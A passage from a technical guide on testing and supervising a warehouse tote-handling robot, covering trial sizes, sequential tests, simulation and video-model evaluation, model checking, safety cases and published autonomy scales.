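where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three failures in 100 totes give an interval from 1.0% to 8.5%. At the bottom of that range the tote robot earns money comfortably, and at the top it loses money on every shift.

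### What it costs to show parity

Testing for parity with people takes more trials than testing against a fixed limit, because the human failure rate is uncertain too. If a team tests both robot and human and finds no statistically significant difference, that does not show that the robot is as good as a person. Abuelsamen points out that with 20 runs each, even success rates 20 points apart are not distinguishable. Accepting such a result as parity would make it easier for a robot to pass with fewer trials.

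A proper parity test starts from the opposite assumption, that the robot is worse than people by at least the margin $m$, and the data have to rule this out. The number of runs needed on each side is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_R(1-p_R) + p_H(1-p_H)\bigr]}{\bigl(m - (p_R - p_H)\bigr)^2}$$

where $p_R$ and $p_H$ are the failure rates of the robot and of people. The value $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the team accepts a 5% chance of passing a robot that is worse by the full margin. The value $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means that a robot with the assumed failure rate passes four times in five.

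If the robot and human workers both have a true failure rate of 1% of totes and the margin is half a percentage point, the formula gives about 4,900 runs for the robot and as many for people. The robot's runs would take 82 hours, and the human runs would take 49 hours at 100 totes an hour. The human runs should come from several workers.

Judging a robot that is better than people takes far fewer runs than judging one whose failure rate is close to theirs. If the robot fails on 0.5% of totes and people fail on 1%, about 920 runs each for the robot and for people are enough.

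### Choosing the margin

The margin is squared in the formula, so it largely determines how many runs are needed. When both failure rates are equal, doubling the margin to one percentage point cuts the 4,900 runs to about 1,220, and halving it to a quarter of a point raises them to 19,600. This gives a team a reason to choose a generous margin. Yet if people fail on 1% of totes, even a half-point margin lets through a robot that fails on almost 1.5%.

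The margin should be based on what failures cost, not on the testing budget. Using the earlier cost figures, the tote robot's margin is five points if a failure takes two minutes of a technician's time, but only about 0.15 of a point if a failure sends out a wrong item. If people and the robot both fail on 1% of totes, a parity test with a margin of 0.15 of a point needs more than 50,000 runs each. At 60 totes an hour, the robot's runs would take over a month of round-the-clock work. Widening the margin would shorten the test, but it could also let a robot pass when its failures cost too much. An owner who cannot pay for the full test can instead reduce the cost of failures, for example by adding an inspector further down the line, or can start the robot under closer supervision and keep counting failures.

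Margins can also add up. Suppose the maker releases four new controllers, and the owner tests each against the one before with a margin of half a point. The robot could pass every test and end up performing two points worse than it did with the first controller. The owner should therefore test each new version against the original human baseline, unless the job has changed.

### Stopping a trial early

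The trials described so far have a fixed length, even when the answer looks obvious halfway through. Checking the results as they arrive and stopping when they look favourable is not valid. Someone who compares two equally good controllers and applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points in the trial has about a 14% chance of declaring one better.

A sequential test has rules that account for checking the results repeatedly during a trial. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one for comparing two controllers by pass or fail. The team first sets the permitted chance of error and the maximum number of runs. After each pair of runs, the test either stops in favour of one controller or continues. If the evidence is still weak when the maximum is reached, the test gives no verdict. The paper reports that this test needed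 up to 32% fewer runs than other sequential tests.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a later version that also accepts scores between pass and fail, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, built on a running total that behaves like a gambler's purse:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\bigl[1 + \xi_n\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\bigr], \qquad X_0 = 1$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the results, from 0 to 1, of the new and old controllers in the $n$th pair of runs. The stake $\xi_n$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team must set before the pair runs. With a stake of 0.5, the purse grows by half when the new controller succeeds and the old one fails, halves in the opposite case, and stays the same if the results match. The team declares the new controller better when the purse reaches 20.

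The threshold of 20 limits the chance of wrongly concluding that the new controller is better to 5%. If it is no better than the old one, the purse does not grow on average, so the chance that the purse ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20, however often anyone checks. In this example, eight wins without a loss are enough to reach the threshold.

Most buyers need to check a robot against a limit rather than compare two controllers. An older sequential method, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, suits that case. For the 3% intervention limit, a suitable rule starts a running total at 1, multiplies it by 0.98/0.97 for each tote that needs no help and by 2/3 for each that does, and accepts the robot when the total reaches 20. A robot at the limit is accepted at most one time in 20. A robot that needs help on only 1% of totes is accepted after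 about 490 totes on average, which takes eight hours instead of the 27 in the fixed plan. However, because the rule allows stopping early, even a robot that never fails needs 293 totes, compared with 99 in a trial planned from the start to permit no failures.

### Graded scores

Pass-or-fail scoring counts a tote that arrives with its label facing the wrong way the same as a tote the robot never touched. A graded score gives partial credit. The tote robot might earn a fifth of a point each for gripping the tote, lifting it, carrying it across, setting it down upright, and turning the label towards the packers.

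Snyder and colleagues replayed recorded runs from a study at the Toyota Research Institute to measure how many runs each test would save. On five tasks with real robots, the original plan called for 500 runs. The 2025 test on pass-or-fail results needed 376, and their 2026 test on graded scores, with six to eight levels for each task, needed 286. In simulation, the plan called for 2,000 runs, the pass-or-fail test needed 1,280, and the graded test needed 598. One simulated task, separating fruit, took 77 runs per controller to decide with pass-or-fail results and 18 with graded scores.

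Most of the gain seems to come from using graded scores. Given the same graded scores from real robots, an existing sequential method needed 260 runs, slightly fewer than the new method. The savings are largest where one controller is clearly better. On one of the five real-robot tasks, no method reached a decision within the planned 50 runs per controller.

Graded scores help developers choose between controllers, but deciding whether a robot meets an acceptance limit requires pass-or-fail results. For example, a controller that places every tote correctly but always leaves the label facing the wrong way could average 0.8 without completing a single job. A controller that finishes 70% of totes perfectly but fails to grip the rest would average only 0.7.

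### When runs are not independent

Every calculation above assumes that each run is a fresh draw. Runs on the same morning share the same light, the same batch of totes and the same slightly worn gripper. One failure can also cause another, for instance when a tote left askew on the conveyor jams the next. The failures then come in clumps, and 3,000 runs contain less information than 3,000 independent ones. If each session has $b$ runs and the correlation between results in the same session is $\rho$, the trial is worth roughly

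$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (b-1)\rho}$$

independent runs.

Even a weak correlation has a large effect. If a team moves 3,000 totes in 50 one-hour sessions and $\rho = 0.05$, the divisor is 3.95. The trial is then worth about 760 independent runs, and the interval around the failure rate is about twice as wide as it would be if the runs were independent. If the team moves the same 3,000 totes in ten five-hour sessions, the trial is worth fewer than 200 independent runs. Spreading a trial over many days and several batches of totes takes little extra effort and improves the evidence more than lengthening each session does.

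Nobody can estimate $\rho$ from a record without failures, so the cautious solution is to count sessions. Fifty clean sessions support the claim that fewer than about 6% of sessions contain a failure. This is a much weaker claim than one failure in 1,000 totes, but it doesn't depend on a guess about $\rho$. For robots that work for hours without anyone resetting the scene, *HolidayFactory 1.0* similarly recommends treating the whole stretch of work as the statistical unit or allowing explicitly for the dependence within it. It also warns that corrections for dependence can be unreliable when there are only a few such stretches.

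Sequential tests can also mislead when trials are not independent. Snyder and colleagues state that their tests rely on independent results, so a team that stops after one morning of excellent results may have learned mainly how the robot performs under that morning's conditions.

No correction can account for conditions that never occurred in the trial. If the owner tests the robot in July with half-empty totes, the interval applies only to those conditions. The owner needs to run separate trials for the December rush, when the totes are heavier and temporary staff stack them badly.

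### How researchers test

Published research mostly falls well short of these numbers. Of the 113 papers in Abuelsamen's survey, 89 report an experiment on a real robot, but only 70 say how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is ten. After 15 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%. Papers since 2025 report their trial counts slightly more often, but the counts haven't grown. Abuelsamen, who worked alone and used a language model to help read the papers, treats these figures as lower bounds because any number the survey missed would be counted as unreported. Even so, the survey would have to have missed a great many numbers to change the overall finding.

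Yang and colleagues ran each simulated task in their benchmark ten times per controller, which gives an interval of about ±30 percentage points around a 50% success rate and ±19 around 90%. With 100 runs, these shrink to about ±10 and ±6. They therefore report totals over 120 tasks and advise against reading much into any single one. A warehouse owner can't combine results across tasks in this way, because the tote robot does only one.

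Abuelsamen proposes 100 real runs to report a success rate to within ten percentage points, and 57 matched pairs of runs to detect a 20-point difference between two controllers. In each pair, both controllers start from the same position, so fewer runs are needed because neither controller benefits from easier starts. The figure of 57 is based on an assumption that the controllers' results differ in 30% of pairs. Nobody has yet carried out the full proposal. The 100 runs are meant for laboratory robots that often fail, and are far too few to show that a robot fails no more than once in 1,000 runs.

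Blind comparison has made more progress. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports 612 comparisons among seven controllers at seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picked two controllers at random and hid their names. The person at the robot chose a task, ran both controllers in turn from closely matched starts, scored their progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better. The researchers also ran every controller on every task to produce a reference ranking. The ranking from the blind comparisons was closer to this reference than the ranking from conventional testing at one site.

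This is good evidence that blinding and varied conditions work. But all the sites used the same type of robot arm. According to *RoboColosseum* (2026), a later robot benchmark, the freedom to choose tasks also makes it hard to isolate the effect of any single factor. Abuelsamen adds that Atreya and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A buyer mainly needs to know whether a controller is reliable enough for the job, and the top-ranked of the seven may still fail far too often.

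### Why trials cannot measure rare injuries

The classic calculation for very rare events comes from Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, who asked in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If $\lambda$ is the rate per mile, the chance of no deaths in $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda M}$, and setting this to 5% gives

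$$M = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12 and a half years, or about 274 million miles, without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years, or 8.8 billion miles. At the human rate, about 96 people would die during that test. Waymo's much larger fleet had covered 270 million driverless miles by June 2026, so the smaller distance has only recently come within reach of one company, and through commercial service rather than a trial before launch.

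The same formula works for a warehouse, with hours in place of miles. At the average American rate of 12 recorded injuries per million hours, a site would need 250,000 hours of work without an injury to show that it was no worse than average. For a team of ten, that is again about 12 and a half years. Showing that a site meets a strict limit of one serious injury per million hours would take three million hours without a serious injury. With one person beside each of 100 robots for 6,000 hours a year, that would take five years, and the maker would probably replace the controller several times in that period. If the robots were dangerous, the trial would show this through injuries to people.

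Trials can still measure factors that affect injuries. For example, engineers can repeat an emergency stop with the heaviest tote 50 times and record the longest braking distance. A small motor that opens the gate every ten seconds can complete 2,995 openings in a little over eight hours, enough to rule out a switch that fails once in 1,000 openings. This test will catch a loose wire, but it cannot demonstrate the far higher reliability that performance level *d* requires.

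Near misses are also worth counting because they happen more often than injuries, but they are an uncertain guide to injury risk. A better gripper may cut the number of totes that fall near people's feet by 90% but do nothing to prevent the one time a year that someone restarts the arm while a colleague is inside the cell.

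## Adding simulation, formal proof and a safety case

The owner of the tote robot can use simulation and mathematical proof when physical trials would take too long or endanger people. Both replace part of the real workplace with a model, so their results are only as good as the model. The owner then has to show what all the results together support in a safety case, which is a written argument backed by evidence.

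### How engineers build a simulated test

A simulated test runs the robot's actual controller in a computer model of its workplace. Yang and colleagues build each test by placing objects in a scene, adding a task in words, and then choosing the robot, cameras, lighting and background. A language model can draft the scenes. A physics program lets each draft settle under gravity, and if an object moves more than about two centimetres, the language model receives an error message and tries again. During the test, the simulator draws what the robot's cameras would see, the controller chooses a movement, and the simulator calculates its effect.

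With enough computers, a simulated tote robot could move 10,000 totes overnight. The result would depend on whether the simulation includes what makes the real robot fail. Rigid totes on a flat conveyor are fairly easy to model, but a loose strap is harder because it bends, slides and snags. If the engineers leave out the straps, the simulated robot may never jam, and its 10,000 clean runs will be evidence only about totes without straps.

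### Measuring agreement with reality

Researchers check a simulator by running several controllers both in it and on real robots. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. Many also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how badly the simulator gets the order wrong:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{simulation reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

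Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of controller $i$, and the last factor is 1 if the simulator ranks the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A value of zero means the simulator ranks every pair correctly.

A simulator can score very well on both measures and still mislead a buyer. Take three invented controllers for the tote robot:

| Controller | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
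| A | 97% | 88% |
| B | 96% | 90% |
| C | 80% | 70% |

The simulator ranks B first, but only A actually meets the limit of three interventions per 100 totes. It also predicts that A needs help on 12% of totes, four times the real figure. The correlation is still 0.99 and the MMRV is 0.007, which would be excellent results in a research paper. The correlation is high mainly because C is so much worse than the others.

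Published results also show that a simulator can rank controllers correctly but get their success rates wrong. *DREAM* (2026) describes simulations of two real tasks, putting blocks in a bowl and packing fruit. The simulator ranked three types of controller correctly on both tasks, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. A developer can use such a simulator to choose between controllers, but an owner checking a 3% limit would at least need real runs to correct it.

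### Tests inside learned video models

Matching a physics simulation to a real workplace can take months, so researchers have begun testing controllers inside learned video models. The video model uses the first camera image and the robot's planned movements to generate the images that should follow. The controller then reacts to these images as it would to real ones.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapted the video generator Veo to test robot controllers and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The system ranked eight versions of a controller accurately on five tasks, but its predicted success rates were too low. Each run lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. In some videos, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another one.

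Later results look stronger. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the correlation with a real-robot leaderboard reached 0.989 over eight controllers. But the correlation depends heavily on the choice of video model. *BWM* (2026) compares six video models on the same five controllers and reports correlations from 0.48 to 0.99, measured against a physics simulator rather than real robots.

The errors also go in both directions. Veo made the controllers look worse than they were, while both video models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks too easy, although that comparison had only five real runs per task and controller. One reason video models overestimate success is that they may show a failed grasp as a successful one. The training method in *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced such errors and cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a physics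 simulator. That is still more than twice the tote robot's 3% allowance. Because the direction of the error varies, an owner can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

A new controller may be the hardest to judge in simulation. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar controllers may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Good agreement between simulated and real results for earlier controllers is therefore weak evidence that the simulator will rank a very different one correctly.

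### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A small number of real runs can measure a simulator's error and correct it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this by running some situations both on the robot and in simulation, then adding many simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate of the failure rate is

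$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the failure rate in $N$ extra simulated runs. The second is the correction from $n$ paired runs, where $y_i$ is 1 if the real robot failed and $f_i$ is 1 if its simulated copy failed.

Suppose the real tote robot needs help on 6 of 100 totes, and the simulated robot needs help on 10 copies of the same totes. In 10,000 further simulated runs it needs help on 9%. The corrected estimate is

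$$9\% + (6\% - 10\%) = 5\%$$

How much the simulation adds depends on whether the real and simulated robots fail on the *same* totes. If all six real failures are among the ten simulated ones, the uncertainty falls from roughly ±4.7 percentage points to ±3.9, the same as testing 144 real totes without simulation. If the simulator misses one of the six and predicts five failures that didn't happen, the combined estimate is only as precise as one from about 95 real totes, so the owner would have done better to ignore the simulation. Combining the results helps only if the differences $y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real results do.

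Badithela and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. It saved over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.72 and over 20% when it was 0.59. When the correlation was close to zero, the method saved nothing. Extra simulated runs soon stopped helping because they can't reduce the uncertainty in the correction.

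Pairing simulated runs with real ones takes work because someone has to copy each real starting position into the simulator. *X4Val* (2026) describes a way to combine 5,000 simulated block-stacking runs with 100 real ones without pairing them. The method uses photographs of additional real scenes in which the robot never ran.

Neither approach corrects for rare failures that are missing from both the simulator and the paired sample. Suppose a strap snags on one tote in 1,000 and the simulator has no straps. There is a 90% chance that a sample of 100 paired totes will contain no snags, in which case the correction will not account for them.

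### Proving properties of the decision logic

Model checking is a form of mathematical proof in which a program examines every state that a description of a system can reach. Suppose a robot hands parts to a worker. Its decision logic depends on whether the worker's hand is on the part, whether the robot has recorded a confirmed grip, and whether the gripper is open. Each has two possible values, so there are eight states. The logic allows these steps:

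- The worker can take hold or let go at any time.
- While the worker's hand is on the part, the robot can record the grip as confirmed.
- Once it has recorded a confirmed grip, the robot can open the gripper.

The engineer wants to prove the rule "never release before the grip is confirmed". The model checker starts with no hand on the part, no recorded grip and a closed gripper, and follows every possible sequence of steps from there. It finds none in which the gripper opens without a recorded grip, so the rule holds.

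The robot can still drop the part, though. What the worker needs is a stricter rule, that the gripper opens only while a hand is on the part. In the notation that model checkers use, where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", this is

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{gripper opens} \rightarrow \text{hand on part})$$

This time the model checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks the rule. In it, the worker takes hold, the robot records the grip, the worker lets go, and the gripper opens. The engineer can fix this by making the robot erase the record when the worker lets go, and a second check then proves that the stricter rule holds.

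The proof covers only the model of the robot. In the model, the robot erases the record at the instant the worker lets go. A real sensor may need 0.1 seconds to detect the release, and the gripper could open in that time. The engineer has to add this delay to the model before a proof can cover it. The proof also depends on the rule being the right one, as the first version shows.

Decision logic and safety monitors suit this method because they have relatively few states and their rules are easy to write down. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million combinations, which a computer can search. Even a camera image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has $2^{10{,}000}$ possible versions. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks without trying every input, but mostly for small networks or small changes to an input. The specification for a large controller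 would also be hard to write.

Tools now exist for the easier part. Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues (2026) use *BehaVerify* to check behaviour trees, the diagrams that determine what a robot tries next and what it does if that fails. They have also used it on the monitors that watch a running robot. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a method that lets engineers run the same formal model on the robot that they used in the proof, so what the robot runs is less likely to differ from what they verified.

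When a system has too many states to search completely, engineers can use statistical model checking, as *AS2FM* (2025) does. The program samples possible sequences until it has enough evidence about whether the rule holds. The result is a confidence bound, as in a physical trial, rather than a proof.

### When proof, simulation and experiment disagree

Webster, Western and colleagues (2019), in *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams*, used all three methods to test whether a humanoid robot, BERT 2, could hand an object to a person, and compared the results. The robot was meant to let go only if its sensors showed that the person was looking at the object, had a hand on it and was pulling gently. The target for factory use was success in at least 95% of handovers.

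Model checking at first gave a success rate of almost exactly 100%, and anyone relying on it alone would have approved the robot for the factory. But the robot succeeded in only 80 of 100 handovers in simulation and 88 of 100 with ten volunteers.

The researchers then looked for the causes of the disagreement. The formal model left out the possibility of the robot dropping the object before the handover. The simulation included it but exaggerated it: the drop rate was 20%, compared with 3% in a separate test of the real robot. Some volunteers pulled so gently that the pressure sensor missed the pull, and the motion-tracking system sometimes lost the object.

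Correcting the sensor error rates in the formal model hardly changed the calculated success rate, because the model let each sensor retry until it gave the right reading. On the real robot, a sensor failure usually made the handover fail. When the researchers allowed only one reading per handover, the calculated success rate fell to 90%. Adding dropped objects to the model lowered it to 88.2%.

The simulation also revealed a fault that nobody had seen in the experiments. In one of 500 simulated handovers, the control program crashed because its movement planner did not respond in time. Adding this fault brought the formal result to 88.0%, compared with 87.8% in simulation and 88% in the experiment.

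The researchers had adjusted both models to match the experiment, so this close agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be. The 88 successes in 100 trials are also compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%, which rules out the 95% target but is far too wide a range to justify decimal places. The list of faults that the disagreements exposed is a more valuable result than the agreement.

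Other requirements showed that a method can miss a problem entirely. The robot broke its speed limit at the start of about a fifth of the physical runs, but the formal model did not include speed. Another rule required the robot's hand to move slowly within ten centimetres of a person. The simulation never tested this rule because the simulated person never came that close, though real people often did. A report of "no violations" should therefore include the number of times the rule applied.

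### Searching for failures on purpose

Engineers can also look for conditions in which the robot fails. For the tote robot, they might dim the lights, wrap a tote in shiny film, hang a strap from each corner in turn, or have a colleague put a tote on the conveyor by hand. Simulation lets them try dangerous combinations without risking injury, and vary one factor at a time to see which matters most.

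Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to pictures of real scenes, then ran a controller in the edited scenes. Their system correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. In one case, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached for a more familiar banana.

The researchers also searched for dangerous behaviour. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and a person's hand was near the block, the simulated gripper touched the hand. When told to close a laptop, the simulated robot closed it with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The researchers reproduced both results on the real robot with props, because the failures might have existed only in the video model.

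The share of failures in such a search is not the failure rate in service. If $w_c$ is the share of real work done under condition $c$, and $p_c$ is the failure rate under that condition, the service rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c\,p_c$$

Say the robot fails on 1% of ordinary totes, 20% of totes in low sunlight and 30% of totes wrapped in film. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 17%. If 97% of real totes are ordinary, 2% arrive in low sunlight and 1% are wrapped in film, the failure rate in service is about 1.7%.

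The owner can estimate each condition's share from a few weeks of records. But if engineers keep adjusting a scene until the robot fails, they can't convert that failure into a rate, because the scene doesn't belong to a condition with a known share. They can still use the failure to identify a fault to repair or to justify restricting the robot's use. After the repair, the team should also test the robot on new variations of the scene, because a retrained controller may handle the exact scene that failed and little else.

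### A safety case for the tote robot

A safety case brings the evidence together in support of one claim about a stated use. For the tote robot, the main claim might be that it can work behind its fence, with a technician clearing jams, without causing more than one serious injury per million hours. An engineer then turns the hazards already listed for the cell into smaller claims:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
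|---|---|---|---|
| The arm can't hit the technician while she clears a jam | Opening the gate stops it, whatever the controller commands | Calculated failure rate, repeated gate openings, measured stopping time | Someone has taped down the switch |
| Nobody restarts the arm while she is inside | The reset button is outside, with a view of the whole cell | Model check of the restart logic, inspection of the view | Stacked totes now block the view |
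| A packer can't reach the moving arm | A light curtain stops it first | Stopping distance with the heaviest tote | The curtain ignores passing totes, so a hand beside one gets through |
| A flying tote can't hit anyone | Mesh surrounds the arm's whole swing | Simulated releases from every point, real throws at the weakest panels | December totes are heavier than the ones tested |

The cell's design accounts for the worst command a controller could give, so the owner can replace the learned controller without rewriting the safety case, as long as the arm, its reach and its top speed stay the same.

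The safety case must also add up the risks covered by its smaller claims, because each claim can be well supported while the total risk exceeds the limit in the main claim. The gate function from the earlier example fails dangerously 0.6 times per million hours. If one person works at the cell throughout and every such failure leads to a serious injury, which is a pessimistic assumption, this function alone uses up 60% of the allowance. All the other hazards together may then cause no more than 0.4 injuries per million hours.

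Critics say that safety cases encourage people to collect support for what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire, killing 14 people. A British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that those who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed it was safe anyway, since the type had flown for decades, and that they missed serious design faults.

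Defenders can reply that people have this bias whether or not they write their argument down, and that a written argument at least gives a sceptic something specific to attack. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who work on methods for safety arguments, proposed in 2020 that authors should search for doubts that could defeat each claim and record how they resolved them. Webster and colleagues point to another precaution, separating the argument that a system is safe from the argument that the evidence deserves confidence.

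This reply is convincing only if the search for doubts is genuine. An author can easily fill the last column of the table with objections that are simple to answer, so the owner should give that column to someone who did not design the cell and who has the authority to delay its start. It can help to ask this person to assume that the robot has seriously injured someone within its first year, and to work out how it happened. She should read the documents and also spend time beside the cell, where she might notice a taped-down switch.

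The owner also has to reopen the case when its assumptions change, for instance when heavier totes arrive or someone moves the packers' station. Each doubt in the table should therefore have a named person who checks it at a set interval. ("Judging field records and reducing supervision" covers what the robot's own records can add after it starts work.)

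## Choosing the level of supervision

The safety case for the tote robot is based on the arm working unsupervised, with a technician coming when it jams. The owner could instead pay someone to approve every grip, or have someone check the robot only at the end of the week. Each arrangement lets a person prevent different failures, so the choice depends at least as much on how the robot fails as on how capable it is.

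### The five levels

| Level | What the supervisor does | What she sees | What she can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Commands each movement | The scene, on the spot or through cameras | Any mistake she recognises before she moves |
| Step approval | Accepts or rejects each proposed step | The proposal and the scene before the step | A bad plan, but not a good plan that the robot carries out badly |
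| Continuous watching | Watches and can stop the robot | The robot at work | Harm that develops slowly enough for her to stop it |
| Help on request | Answers calls from the robot or a monitor | Whatever comes with the call | Harm that would follow a detected problem |
| Review afterwards | Reads records and inspects samples | Finished jobs | Repeats of a failure, but not the first one |

Step approval and continuous watching prevent different failures. A supervisor who approves each grip can reject a badly chosen spot, but she can't stop a tote from slipping mid-swing. Continuous watching lets her stop a swing that goes wrong, though she may not know where the arm is heading until it moves.

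Levels of supervision also differ in how much they slow the robot and how much of the technician's time they take. Suppose the tote robot proposes four steps for each tote and the technician takes five seconds to approve each step. The robot waits 20 seconds per tote, so its output falls from 60 totes an hour to 45. The approvals take only 15 minutes of her hour, but they interrupt her 180 times and leave her little time for anything else. Continuous watching doesn't slow the robot, but it takes her whole hour, and her wage is ten times what the $10 robot saves.

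Help on request is much cheaper, but the supervisor isn't called when a failure goes undetected. If the robot fails on 5% of totes and detects 90% of those failures, it fails on one tote in 200 without calling for help. At one tote a minute, that is about one undetected failure every three hours and 20 minutes.

### What the published scales measure

Suppliers often describe a robot by its "level of autonomy", but a high level means little supervision only on some scales.

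The oldest widely used scale comes from work on remote-controlled submarines and their mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out ten levels. At level 1 the person decides everything without help. The computer offers all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives her a limited time to veto the suggestion. From level 7 up it acts without waiting for her. It always tells her afterwards at level 7, tells her only if she asks at level 8, tells her only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores her at level 10.

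Step approval is level 5. Review afterwards is closest to level 8, because the supervisor asks for the records, and help on request is closest to level 9, because the robot decides when to call. The scale puts help on request above review afterwards, although being on call all day takes more attention than reading records once a week. This is because it ranks the person's authority over a decision, which is only loosely related to the time she spends on it. Thomas Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

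*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) replaces the single scale of automation with four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With the parcel-picking arm, for example, cameras gather the information, software analyses the image and motors carry out the pick, but a remote helper chooses the grip point. A single rating for the whole arm would not show that this choice is the only part that needs her.

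Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). Their ten levels depend on whether the person or the robot senses, plans and acts. At the seventh level, the robot does all three and asks for help when it runs into difficulty. At the ninth, the robot also does all three, but a person monitors it continuously. Moving from the seventh level to the ninth can therefore take more of the supervisor's time.

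Newer scales mostly rank the robot. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, rank robots by the skills they have mastered. The levels run from scripted motion (Level 0) through picking varied items, moving through open surroundings and simple handling work to delicate tasks that depend on force (Level 4). Level 0 includes both production lines where technicians must always be on site, and where the robots often stop when the technicians go to lunch, and "dark factories", which robots run without people or lights. A representative of the robot maker FANUC told the analysts that robots in one Japanese factory build another robot every 80 seconds.

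*The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) proposes that American lawmakers define robot autonomy by who does the planning. In a non-autonomous system, a person plans both the movements and the order of actions. In a low-autonomy system, software plans the movements, but people specify the sequence of actions in advance. In a high-autonomy system, the software also chooses the actions, as when a robot told to load a dishwasher works out which items to pick up and where to put them. A scripted welding arm that nobody watches and a humanoid that a person steers from Mexico both count as non-autonomous, so a law that used these classes to decide which robots need a supervisor would treat them alike.

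The chip designer Arm proposed its own scale in 2026. Henry presents its six levels in *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase*, from RL0 for reactive robots to RL5 for self-improving ones, and calls them a starting point. According to Arm's chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, quoted in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework*, the levels are meant to address the inconsistent use of "autonomous". One company's "autonomous" robot may need continuous human supervision, while another company uses the word for a robot that works independently within a bounded area.

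Grisenthwaite sensibly wants suppliers to describe the task, the surroundings and the supervision alongside the level. Arm's level names describe only the robot's behaviour, so a buyer who hears only "RL4" can't tell how many staff to hire. Henry compares the proposal to the SAE levels for cars, but those are useful largely because they define the driver's duties. At SAE Level 2 the driver must supervise all the time, while at Level 4 nobody has to within the conditions the car is designed for.

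The industry may not adopt Arm's scale. Harold, in *Arm extends its AI platform across cloud, mobile, and physical AI*, expects Arm to have trouble selling it to other companies, and says a robot maker using rival technology should not let Arm control the terms. But the scale addresses a real confusion, which Jan Schneider-Kraus of Bosch Robotics describes in a statement of support that Arm publishes. He says people often use the same words for a robot that does well in a demonstration and one that runs in a plant every day.

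| Scale | Levels | What a higher level means |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 10 | The computer decides more and the person has less say |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | A range for each of four functions | More of that function is automatic |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | 10 | The robot does more of the sensing, planning and acting |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | 5 | The robot can do harder physical tasks |
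| Foundation for American Innovation | 3 | The software does more of the planning |
| Henry | 6 | The robot behaves in more sophisticated ways |

Even with all of these, the supplier still needs to state plainly who supervises each step, what that person sees and how soon she can act.

### Five questions

The owner can choose a level by answering five questions about each step of the job, assuming that the safety functions already work without the supervisor:

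1. How bad is the worst failure? The usual failure may be a jam, but the worst may be a broken bottle of acid.
2. Can someone undo it, and at what cost?
3. How much time passes between the first sign of trouble and the harm?
4. Can a person or a monitor see the trouble coming?
5. What failure rate has testing verified?

If the worst failure would do little damage and someone could undo it, the first two answers are almost enough to choose a level. The owner can choose between help on request and review afterwards based on cost, and closer supervision would probably waste money. If the failure would be serious or permanent, the owner can use the next two answers to identify which levels could prevent it.

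Continuous watching works only if

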